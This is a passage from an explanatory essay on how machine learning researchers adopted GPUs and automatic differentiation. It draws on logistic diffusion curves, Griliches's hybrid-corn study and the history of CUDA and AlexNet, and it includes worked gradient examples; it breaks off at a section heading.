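# How quickly machine learning researchers adopted GPUs, automatic differentiation, PyTorch and cloud computing, and what this suggests for AI research assistants

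## What counts as adopting a research tool, and how is the delay measured?

Machine learning researchers, who build computer programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have changed their basic tools several times since 2007. They moved their heaviest calculations onto graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They began using software to compute derivatives they had worked out by hand. Many switched from TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, to Facebook's PyTorch, and some began renting computers over the internet instead of buying them. The newest tools are AI research assistants, meaning any AI system that does part of a research project, from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

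We have dates and counts for the adoption of GPUs, automatic differentiation, PyTorch and cloud computing, and these cases are the nearest thing to a track record for guessing how fast AI assistants will spread through research. However, the measured delay between a better tool appearing and researchers using it can differ by years for the same tool, depending on the start date chosen and what counts as use.

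### The work that the tools change

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for them. A program feeds a batch of examples through the formula, compares the predictions with the right answers and reduces the difference to one number, the loss. Then it computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 3 becomes 1.7. A training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times, and a research project usually needs many runs because researchers try different designs.

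Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and most of these operations do not depend on one another. A GPU therefore finishes the same cycle much sooner than an ordinary processor.

Frameworks, the software libraries for building and training networks, change what researchers have to write. Without one, a researcher with a new design had to derive its gradient on paper and then program it, and a mistake in either step could ruin a run without stopping it. A framework computes exact derivatives of whatever program the researcher wrote, which is called automatic differentiation. Horace He's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (The Gradient, 2019) describes PyTorch and TensorFlow as automatic differentiation tools at their core, and adds that most of the computing happens in lower-level libraries, which chip makers often supply.

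Cloud computing changes who owns the machine and how the researcher pays for it, but not the cycle itself. AI research assistants mostly change the work around the cycle, such as writing code, finding bugs and making sense of results. Their use is also harder to count than GPU use, because a training run either used a GPU or didn't, while an assistant may have suggested one line of a program or written all of it.

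### Three delays

An adoption lag is the time from when a tool becomes available until a stated share of its potential users are using it. The figure means little without the start date and that share.

*Time to demonstration* runs from a tool's release to the first result that convinces the wider field. *Time to majority use* runs from either the release or the demonstration until more than half of the relevant papers, teams or researchers use the tool. *Time to payoff* runs from adoption until research output or speed measurably improves. Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for running general programs on GPUs, in 2007, and the result that convinced most of the field came in 2012, when a network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Time to majority use for GPUs is therefore five years longer when measured from release than from the demonstration.

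Both starting points have problems. A tool's release date is easy to look up, but its first version may be of little use to most researchers. A demonstration date is a judgement people make afterwards, because during a shift they can't be sure whether the convincing result has already come.

Measuring the delay also requires choosing an end point. Studies of how technologies spread often measure how long adoption takes to reach saturation, the point where use stops growing. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025), a study of renewable energy in off-grid communities, calls the timing of saturation an inconsistent basis for comparing places. The point where a tool reaches 50% use is easier to identify, but a tool whose use levels off at 40% never reaches it, however quickly it got to 40%.

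### The S-curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which gives an S shape on a graph. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share that uses the tool at time t, K is the ceiling at which the share stops rising, b is the slope, or how steeply use rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Early on, the exponential term is large and P is close to zero. As the term shrinks towards zero, P approaches K. The growth rate is bP(K − P)/K, so it depends on both how many people already use the tool and how many eventual users have yet to adopt it. One explanation is contagion, in which people are more likely to take up a tool when more of those around them have it.

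The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling follows from rewriting the formula as ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, which is a straight line in t. The left side is ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2 at 10% of the ceiling and ln(9) ≈ 2.2 at 90%, a difference of ln(81) ≈ 4.4. Since the line rises by b each year, the climb takes ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b years. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the time between any two fractions of the ceiling, p₁ and p₂, as (1/b) × ln[(1 − p₁)p₂ / ((1 − p₂)p₁)].

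Suppose a hypothetical tool has a ceiling of 80% of researchers, a slope of 1.1 per year and a = −3.3, with time counted from its release. The curve passes 10% of the ceiling (8% of researchers) after one year and 90% of the ceiling (72%) after five, so the climb takes 4.4/1.1 = 4 years. It passes half of all researchers after about 3.5 years, which is the time to majority use from release. With half the slope, the climb would take eight years. With the original slope and a ceiling of 45%, the climb would still take four years, but the tool would never reach majority use.

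The formula in this example puts use at nearly 3% on release day, which can't be right for a tool nobody could get the day before. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting point, and anyone who fits one must choose a starting point by convention.

Fitting a curve too early causes more trouble. While use is far below the ceiling K, the formula is almost the same as K × e^a × e^(bt), so the data can determine K × e^a but not K by itself. A tool that will eventually reach 30% of researchers and one that will reach 95% can therefore look alike in their first years.

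### Hybrid corn

Describing adoption by an origin, a slope and a ceiling comes from research on farming. In *Hybrid Corn*, an economics dissertation, Griliches (1957) studied how American farmers took up hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn and which commonly yielded 15 to 20% more than the older kind. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and in 132 smaller districts within them. The origin was the date at which a curve passed 10% of its ceiling, which Griliches took as a sign that good seed was on sale in commercial quantities. The table below shows how far the three numbers can vary separately, using four of the states. Its last column is 4.4 divided by the slope.

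| State | Origin | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 97% | 7.1 |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Alabama began planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa. Griliches objected to blaming this delay on cautious farmers, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and the South had no satisfactory ones before the middle 1940s. The lag in availability depended on publicly funded experiment stations and on seed companies, which went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. Only the lag in acceptance depended on the farmers. The same distinction applies to research software, where a tool may be on general release for years before it can do what a particular subfield needs.

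Profit also explained much of the difference in slopes. Hybrids raised yields by a roughly constant percentage, so a farm with high yields gained more bushels per acre, and a farm with more corn gained more in total. Earlier yield and corn acreage per farm accounted for about two thirds of the variation in slopes between states. Griliches reasoned that a larger gain is a stronger incentive and that people notice it sooner. The same two variables explained about 70% of the variation in ceilings between states, but much less of the variation between districts. Where corn was a marginal crop, some farmers had nothing to gain from the new seed and never switched.

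Sutch (2011) disputed part of this in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought*, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage at planting time in 1936. In his account, the first adopters responded to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. The 1936 drought then persuaded others by showing that one hybrid coped well with dry weather, and the extra sales paid for research that produced better seed. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, used Griliches's archive and found that hybrids yielded more across a wide range of weather, which supports the original account. But in the Iowa field trials of 1926 to 1941, the lead of hybrids widened in extreme heat, as Sutch's argument requires. Meyers and Rhode also point out that Griliches ignored relative seed prices, although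 hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed in the late 1930s and only about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. The link between profit and speed of adoption looks sound for the country as a whole, but it is least secure for the early years in Iowa, where adoption was fastest.

The corn figures are a limited guide to other technologies for two further reasons. First, a national curve hides differences between areas. By Sutch's dates, farmers could buy hybrid seed from 1925, and it took about two decades to cover 70% of the nation's corn acreage, while Iowa went from 10% to 90% in four years. Griliches noted that combining areas that start at different times gives a flatter slope than the areas have separately, and the same must hold for a field made up of computer vision, language processing and other specialities. Second, the gain from hybrid corn was large. Estimates for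 Kansas put the return at 300 to 1,000% of the extra cost of the seed, and Griliches warned against applying the numerical results to other innovations, especially those that need heavy investment or improve less on what they replace.

Hybrid corn also shows why "use" needs a definition. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrids the first time, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was higher than the share of acres planted with it. Asking researchers whether they have "used AI" likewise groups those who once asked a chatbot to fix a line of code with those who do all their programming through an agent.

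### Ways of counting users

Nobody keeps acreage records for research tools, and historians of machine learning have to piece the curves together from several kinds of evidence.

Mentions in papers are the most plentiful evidence of adoption. He's count for The Gradient came from searching every paper from the main machine learning conferences for the names of the two frameworks. But a mention does not always mean the researchers used the tool. Schindler and Dietze (2021), in *SoMeSci*, labelled 3,756 software mentions in life-science articles by hand and found that 2,998, about 80%, reported that the researchers had used the software. Another 321 only referred to it, and the rest announced new software. Automatic extraction also adds errors. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) cites hand checks in which 23 to 46% of the sampled "software mentions" were not software. This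 is less of a problem for a distinctive word like "PyTorch" than for "cloud", which in a computer vision paper may well be part of "point cloud", a set of points in space.

Formal citations are a cleaner measure of software use than informal mentions, but they miss too much. *Don't mention it* (2024) reports an earlier finding that only 39% of biology papers that mentioned software cited a formal publication about it. For that reason, *The software space of science* (2026) instead uses informal mentions from 20 million articles to measure what scientists use. Both methods miss researchers who use a tool without naming it.

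Contest entries show actual use more directly, because teams often describe how they built their systems. But contestants don't represent researchers as a whole. They work on a fixed problem against a deadline, so they benefit more from a faster chip than a theorist with one small experiment to run. The samples are also small, and a list of winners leaves out losing teams that used the same tool.

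Code repositories show which library a program calls, which is hard to fake. But they cover only researchers who publish their code, and raw totals include class exercises and abandoned copies. Repositories are also hard to match to papers. In the hand checks that *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* cites, 65.4% of the automatic links from a software mention to a repository led to the wrong software.

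Surveys can ask directly how often people use a tool and for what, and for AI assistants they are often the only source, but most people don't answer them. Griliches's acreage figures came from mail questionnaires with a non-response rate of about 70%. The officials who processed the replies were told to use a growth curve when in doubt, which may have made the data seem to fit such curves better than they did, though Griliches read the officials' correspondence and thought the effect small. If 30% of researchers reply to a survey and 60% of those use a tool, the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if no one else uses it, to 88%, if everyone else does. The extremes are unlikely, but enthusiasts may well be more likely to reply, which would make the survey overstate use.

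Growth in the field distorts all of this evidence. Horace He counted papers at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and found that those mentioning PyTorch rose from 82 in 2018 to 280 in 2019, while those mentioning TensorFlow rose from 116 to 125. PyTorch's share of the two rose from 41% to 69%, although the number of TensorFlow papers didn't fall. Some authors surely switched, but the totals would look the same if every TensorFlow user had kept using it and many newcomers had started with PyTorch. Only a count that follows the same authors from year to year can separate switching from growth in the field.

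## How long did GPUs take to become the normal way to train neural networks?

The time to demonstration for GPUs was about five and a half years, from the release of CUDA in February 2007 to the ImageNet win in the autumn of 2012. Most ImageNet competitors were using GPUs about a year later. Majority use across AI research as a whole seems to have taken several more years, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

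### Why a GPU suits neural networks

In a simple layer of a neural network, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs needs 500,000 multiplications for each training example, and the outputs can all be computed at the same time. Computing the gradient takes mostly the same kind of sums in the opposite direction. A CPU has a few powerful cores and uses much of its area to store recently used data and work out which instruction comes next. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic, because drawing a scene means repeating one calculation for every pixel. The Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 small cores.

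Training steps also have to run in order, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the previous one. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) pointed out in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that this makes it hard to give different examples to different computers and add up the results at the end. A GPU avoids the problem by dividing the work within a single step.

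The main difficulty was that a GPU has its own memory, and copying data into it from the rest of the computer is slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers on a GPU, the job took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying. They therefore kept all the weights on the GPU throughout training and copied examples over only occasionally, in large chunks.

### Programming a GPU before and after CUDA

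Before 2007, researchers had to express a calculation as graphics to run it on a GPU. Typically they stored the numbers as pixel colours, wrote the calculation as a drawing instruction and read the answer from the resulting picture. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes such programs as hard to write and debug, but cites two groups that had neural networks running on GPUs by 2005. One group had built a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across every part of an image. It ran about four times faster than on a CPU, a modest speedup given how hard the programs were to write.

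CUDA grew out of Brook, a language for general computing on graphics cards that Ian Buck developed as a doctoral student at Stanford. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and publicly released the first CUDA development kit on 15 February 2007. With CUDA, a researcher could write a function in an extended version of C, and the card would run thousands of copies of it at once, each on its own piece of the data.

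Researchers no longer had to write their programs as graphics operations, but they still had to fit their algorithms to the chip. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, spent much of their effort on this. The fast memory shared by a group of parallel copies of the program held only 16 kilobytes, a small fraction of the size of one of the network's intermediate images. They therefore loaded an image a few rows at a time and used each pixel 128 times before replacing it. They merged two kinds of layer into one to save space in the card's main memory, and they chose 8 by 8 filters because 64 calculations matched how the card groups its work.

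Early CUDA users therefore had to be capable low-level programmers, and they still had to work out gradients by hand. In the terms Griliches used for hybrid corn, GPUs were on sale in 2007, but a version that the average machine learning researcher could use was not yet available.

### Results before AlexNet

Raina and colleagues published the first widely noticed speedups from GPUs. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time, up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU. Training one network with 100 million weights took about a day on the GPU and would have taken several weeks on the CPU. The comparison was reasonably fair because the CPU program used a highly optimised library.

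The speedup depended heavily on network size. The GPU was 13 times faster than the dual-core machine for the smallest network tested and 73 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million weights. Processing a million examples with the largest network took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the dual-core machine. The deep belief networks that other groups had recently published had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, so people working at that scale stood to gain much less from a GPU than the headline figure suggests. People who wanted bigger networks had no practical way to train them without one.

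In December of the same year, Scherer and Behnke reported that a GPU ran convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster than a CPU. The CPU program used only one core, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 70-fold speed-up that Raina and colleagues reported. One pass over a training example took 34 milliseconds on the GPU and 3.75 seconds on the CPU.

The next results were about accuracy. In March 2010 Cireşan and colleagues reported an error of 0.35% on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which are used for testing. The previous record was 0.39%, so the new network got four more test digits right. It was a plain neural network with 12 million weights, and it beat much more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which ran the main calculations about 40 times faster than a CPU. Without the GPU, the same training would have taken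 roughly six months. The result was striking to people who cared about plain neural networks, but computer vision researchers who preferred other methods could easily ignore it.

In January 2011 the same Swiss group (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported, in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, the best published results on MNIST and on two collections of object images, NORB and CIFAR-10. The error on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, was 19.5%. Two months later *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that combining several GPU-trained networks beat every earlier method on MNIST, and that GPUs gave a speedup of more than 50 times. Between May 2011 and September 2012 the group's convolutional network won four image competitions. Anyone who followed these results had good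 reason to take up GPUs more than a year before AlexNet.

### Google's CPU cluster and the reply on GPUs

In 2012 a team at Google trained one of the largest neural networks of its time without GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training the network for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. The network had a billion connections and learned from 10 million unlabelled images from the internet. Some of its units learned to respond to human faces, and others to cats. Starting from this network's learned features, the team reached 15.8% accuracy at sorting images into 20,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

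A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, got similar results from three servers with four gaming GPUs in each. Their network of 1.8 billion weights also developed a unit that could tell faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. With 16 servers they trained a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, using less than 2% as many machines as Google had. The larger network's best units were slightly worse than the smaller network's at recognising faces, bodies and cats.

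Google's team knew about GPUs when it chose CPUs, since Andrew Ng co-wrote the 2009 GPU paper as well as the Google paper and the 2013 reply. There was also a technical reason to prefer CPUs for a neural network of this size. Coates and colleagues estimated that a GPU could hold perhaps 250 million weights, so a billion-weight network had to be split across several cards. Copying a gigabyte of weights between servers over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute a gradient, so the cards would have been idle nearly all the time. Coates and colleagues bought much faster InfiniBand network equipment and wrote software to divide each layer among the GPUs. Even then, their first version of the central calculation ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards that could do more than a trillion, and they had to change the structure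 of the neural network to speed it up.

A company that already owned thousands of CPU machines could keep using them and avoid all of this work, which suggests one reason why a rich laboratory was not first to the better tool. Researchers with small budgets had a stronger incentive to learn CUDA, because the GPU was their only way to train a large network. Coates and colleagues wrote that Google's level of resources was probably beyond most deep learning researchers.

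### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, had already written CUDA code for training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, persuaded him to try the much larger ImageNet data, and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton joined the project. They submitted their entry, now known as AlexNet, on 30 September 2012.

AlexNet had 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at home on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which launched at about $500 each. The network did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so each card ran half of it. Training took five to six days for 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

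AlexNet had an error of 16.4% in the ImageNet competition, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. NVIDIA's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing* reports a talk by Rob Fergus, a computer scientist at New York University, who called the result "a big surprise" of a kind rare in the field. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a history of recent AI, treats AlexNet, rather than the release of CUDA, as the event that established GPUs as essential hardware for deep learning.

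The lead of four digits on MNIST and the lead of ten percentage points on ImageNet came from the same approach, on the same brand of chip. ImageNet had 1,000 categories and a public ranking, so its leading competitors, computer vision specialists who used other methods, could see their own entries lose.

### What ImageNet competitors did next

The competition is the best-measured case of the shift, because the organisers published every team's score and often its method. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reviews the first five years. The table gives the lowest classification error without extra training data.

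| Year | Teams | Lowest error | Use of deep convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | No large ones |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | No large ones |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | The winner only |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | The "vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Almost all teams |

The older methods had more or less stalled by 2012. The other five teams that year had errors between 26.2% and 34.5%, and none beat the 2011 winner, although the categories had changed slightly. By 2013, nine of the 18 teams in the classification task had copied AlexNet's method and improved on its result, and the best of them cut its error by more than a quarter.

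Most of the rise from one team in six in 2012 to the vast majority in 2013 came from teams that had not taken part the year before. Only three of the 24 teams in 2013 shared members with a 2012 team. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%, drops so large that a change of method is the obvious explanation. Tokyo's fell only from 26.2% to 24.4%. Some members of the other 21 teams had surely used older methods elsewhere, so the team lists give only a rough idea of how many researchers switched.

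These counts are of neural networks, so they measure GPU use only indirectly. A team could use a GPU without a neural network, as Amsterdam did in 2011, when it used a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, trained on a GPU to win the task of locating objects. Using a large neural network without a GPU was much harder. Fergus estimated that GPUs were about 50 times faster than CPUs, and at that rate AlexNet's training would have taken eight to ten months on CPUs instead of five to six days. Teams had roughly three months to prepare their entries, according to NVIDIA (2015), so a team using a large network needed a GPU unless it had a large cluster or started from a network someone else had trained.

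Nvidia also contributed to the change. In 2015 it wrote that for the past two years it had provided hardware to teams that needed GPUs, and it offered that year's teams free use of GPU servers in IBM's cloud. This support may have sped up the shift among small teams, but it can't explain much of it. The organisers' page, ImageNet (2014), dates the 2014 offer to 15 July, ten weeks after the data came out and one month before the deadline. By then most entrants had already been using convolutional networks for a year. Most university laboratories could also afford two gaming cards.

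The change was probably faster in the competition than in research generally. Competitors could see exactly how much the new method improved results, and later teams could build on Krizhevsky's public code.

### The lags

The table gives the lag for several choices of start and end.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First GPU networks cited above (2005) | AlexNet (2012) | About 7 years |
| CUDA (February 2007) | Raina and colleagues (June 2009) | A little over 2 years |
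| CUDA | Record on MNIST (March 2010) | About 3 years |
| CUDA | AlexNet (September 2012) | About 5½ years |
| AlexNet | Most ImageNet entries (2013) | About 1 year |
| CUDA | Most ImageNet entries | About 6½ years |
| AlexNet | Nvidia passes Intel in AI papers (2018) | About 6 years |
| CUDA | Nvidia passes Intel in AI papers | About 11 years |

The last two rows come from Yousuf, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction*. They built a program that extracts details such as computer hardware from research papers, and ran it on AI papers from a large public archive. Intel was the hardware maker named most often until Nvidia overtook it in 2018.

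This is weak evidence for a six-year lag after AlexNet. In a check against 145 hand-labelled papers, only 34% of the computing resources the program extracted were correct, and it found 53% of those it should have found. The count also leaves out papers that name more than one of Intel, Nvidia and AMD, such as those reporting an Nvidia card in a machine with an Intel processor. This probably makes Nvidia's rise look later than it was. Many AI papers also deal with logic, planning or other subjects where a GPU is of little use, so a late date partly reflects the mixture of subjects and is a poor guide to when people who train neural networks adopted GPUs. The date by which most neural network researchers used GPUs is most likely between 2013 and 2018, and closer to 2013 in computer vision.

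### A delay in adopting GPUs or in accepting neural networks?

CUDA made training dozens of times faster, and the people who were already trying to train large neural networks took it up fairly quickly. Groups at Stanford, in Bonn and in Lugano had published results with it within about three years. Most other researchers had no large neural networks to speed up. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011, for example, used support vector machines or similar methods on hand-designed image features. If these researchers are not counted as potential users, the adoption lag for GPUs was short, and the five and a half years from CUDA to AlexNet were the time the field took to accept neural networks.

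The two delays were linked, though. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody had trained very large plain networks on MNIST because deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, and because a proper test would have taken weeks or months on a CPU. Slow hardware limited the evidence for neural networks, and without more evidence, few people had a reason to learn GPU programming.

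Doubts about neural networks explain only part of the delay. Some of it came from the difficulty of using GPUs. GPUs could speed up rival methods as well. Raina and colleagues cite work from 2008 that ran support vector machines on them, and the Amsterdam team did so at ImageNet in 2011. Google's team believed in large neural networks strongly enough to use 1,000 machines for three days, but still used CPUs in 2012.

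Neither explanation covers the role of large datasets. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) points out that some kinds of model gain more than others from extra data and computing. Support vector machines often do better than neural networks on small datasets but fall behind on large ones. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, an established object recognition contest, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories. ImageNet's competition, which began that year, had more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was sceptical of neural networks, what it would take to convince people. Malik suggested PASCAL, Hinton replied that it was too small, and Malik then proposed ImageNet. The ImageNet competition, which finally convinced the field, had existed for only about two of the five and a half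 years.

The peak speed of GPUs rose by only about half between Scherer and Behnke's GTX 285 in 2009, at 1,063 billion operations a second, and the GTX 580 that Krizhevsky used, at about 1,580 billion. Memory was a tighter limit, because AlexNet took up about 2 gigabytes on each of its two cards and the older card had only 1 gigabyte. But four of the older cards would have had enough in total, and Scherer and Behnke already had desktop computers with eight GPUs each. A well-equipped group could therefore, in principle, have trained something like AlexNet at the end of 2009. It would have had to split the network across at least four cards and do without dropout, a newer technique that switches off random units during training to stop the network memorising its examples, and the ImageNet competition had not yet begun.

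Dotan and Milli take the argument about data further. They say the 2012 competition showed that neural networks were better and also moved the field towards judging methods in settings with plenty of data and computing, where neural networks do best. Researchers who cared more about small datasets or interpretable models could reasonably have reached a different verdict. However, the organisers had set the rules before large neural networks entered, and the teams with rival methods had accepted them. AlexNet's win is hard to dispute as a result about recognising objects in a million photographs. Dotan and Milli's argument is stronger against the next step, when people took success on one benchmark as a sign that neural networks would do well on most problems. Later results in speech, language and games largely confirmed that expectation, but nobody could have known this in 2012.

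Researchers seem to have spent most of the time from CUDA to AlexNet waiting for convincing evidence, which required GPUs, a large dataset and better training methods together. A smaller part of the delay came from the difficulty of writing GPU code. We can therefore learn little from this case about how fast researchers adopt a tool whose benefit they can see on the first day.

### How fast new GPUs replace old ones

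Once GPUs were the normal hardware, researchers only had to decide whether to upgrade each time Nvidia released a faster model. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the best record of how quickly they upgraded, in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They collected 13,921 papers from the three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs each paper reported. On 400 papers labelled by hand, the extracted chip names were reliable, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong names.

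GPUs had no serious competitor in these papers. About 6,900 named a GPU model that the researchers could identify, while only 167 mentioned a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks. The most common GPU changed once in the six years:

| Chip | Announced by Nvidia | Most reported in language-processing papers |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | May 2017 | 2020 to 2022 |
| A100 | May 2020 | From 2023 |
| H100 | March 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 |

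The A100 became the most reported chip about three years after its announcement. The H100 first appeared in the papers in 2024 and was still reported less often than the A100 in 2025, more than three years after its announcement. The V100 already led when the study period began, less than three years after Nvidia announced it, so the figures don't show when it took the lead.

Three years is a long lag for a change that requires so little work from researchers. Programs written for a V100 generally run on an A100 with few or no changes, and the benefit is easy to predict from the published speeds. The most likely causes are money and supply, since universities tend to keep their servers for several years and new chips are expensive and often scarce at first. Publication also adds some months, because the experiments in a paper are run well before the conference. In Griliches's terms, most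 of this lag is probably a lag in availability.

These dates are somewhat uncertain because half of the papers did not name a GPU that Chen and colleagues could identify. The share that did rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, so the dates for the early years are based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative share of papers. Chen and colleagues found little sign that industry involvement or the number of institutions predicted which papers reported their hardware, but they could not check whether people with older cards were less likely to mention them. If they were, the A100 may have taken over somewhat later than the papers suggest.

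New chips were only part of the reason computing power grew. Among papers that gave both the model and the number of GPUs, the median peak capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, nearly 14 times as much. The later figure equals four A100s. The share of papers that used only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9% over the same period, as setups with three to eight became more common. Papers with an author from industry reported about 85% more capacity than others from the same year, conference and topic. By 2025, almost every group in this field that reported its hardware used GPUs, and the groups differed mainly in how many GPUs they had and how new those GPUs were.

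## How did researchers stop working out gradients by hand?

Most people who train neural networks probably stopped deriving gradients by hand between 2014 and 2017. In 1970, a student in Helsinki had described the method that replaced this work. Researchers therefore adopted it more than four decades after the idea appeared, but only a few years after the first software that they could easily use. The same software also took over most of the GPU programming.

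### A gradient by hand

Take a network with one input, x, and two weights. It multiplies x by w₁, squares the result, and multiplies the square by w₂ to make a prediction. Few real networks use squaring, but it keeps the numbers simple. The loss L is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer, t:

L = (w₂(w₁x)² − t)²

To train the network, a researcher needs the derivative of L with respect to each weight. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of a nested formula as a product of the derivatives of its parts:

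∂L/∂w₂ = 2(w₂(w₁x)² − t) × (w₁x)²

∂L/∂w₁ = 2(w₂(w₁x)² − t) × w₂ × 2w₁x × x

Suppose x = 2, t = 4, w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. The prediction is 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 and the loss is (4.5 − 4)² = 0.25. The derivative of the loss is 9 with respect to w₂ and 6 with respect to w₁.

The researcher then had to turn both formulas into code. Someone who forgot the 2 that comes from squaring w₁x would get a gradient of 3 instead of 6 for w₁ and might never notice, because 3 has the right sign and the loss would probably still fall. Every design change also meant more calculus. Replacing the square with another function changes the formula for w₁, and adding a weight before w₁ requires a new formula, longer than the other two.

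### The same gradient by reverse mode

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation treats a program as a chain of simple steps, such as one multiplication or one subtraction, whose derivatives are built into the software. In the forward pass, the program runs as usual while the software records each step and its result. In the backward pass, the software starts from the loss and computes how fast the loss changes with each earlier result.

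| Step | Forward result | Backward calculation | Derivative of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = w₁ × x | 3 | 0.5 × 2a | 3 |
| h = a² | 9 | 1 × w₂ | 0.5 |
| p = w₂ × h | 4.5 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| e = p − t | 0.5 | 1 × 2e | 1 |
| L = e² | 0.25 | start | 1 |

The forward pass goes down the table and the backward pass goes up it. Each backward calculation multiplies the derivative from the row below by the derivative of the step in that row. For example, raising h by a small amount raises p by w₂ times as much, so the derivative for h is 1 × 0.5. The derivatives for the weights come last. The one for w₂ is p's derivative times h, or 1 × 9 = 9, and the one for w₁ is a's derivative times x, or 3 × 2 = 6. Both match the results worked out by hand.

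The software never needs a formula for the whole network. If the researcher replaces the square with another function, the software just uses the rule it already has for that function. When one result feeds into several later steps, the software adds up the contributions from all of them. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the method also handles loops and branches, because any program that has finished running leaves a plain list of the steps it took.

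### Why one backward pass is enough

The backward pass computed the derivative for p once and used it for both weights. In a large network, millions of weights share intermediate derivatives in the same way.

A multiplication u = v × w takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one each for the derivatives for v and w, which makes three in total. Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) gives exactly three as the ratio for programs that use only additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications. For programs in general, Baydin and colleagues say that computing the gradient takes less than six times as many operations as running the function, and typically two or three times as many. The ratio does not depend on the number of weights, because each forward step has one matching backward step.

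A simple way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one weight at a time, rerun the network and see how the loss changes. With AlexNet's 60 million weights, this would take 60 million extra runs for a single training step. Forward-mode automatic differentiation gives exact derivatives, but for only one input at a time, so it would also need a separate run for each weight. Baydin and colleagues timed both methods and reverse mode on a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables. Nudging took 28.6 times as long as computing the formula itself, forward mode 7.7 times and reverse mode 2.0 times. With eight variables, reverse mode took 2.2 times as long, so its relative running time hardly changed as the problem grew.

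Reverse mode uses a lot of memory, however, because the software has to keep results from the forward pass for the backward pass. A network can fill a GPU's memory even when its weights take up only a small part of it. Software can save memory by discarding some results and recomputing them later. Baydin and colleagues cite a 2016 method that cut memory use by up to 95% in one case, while adding 33% to computing time.

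### Four decades with few users
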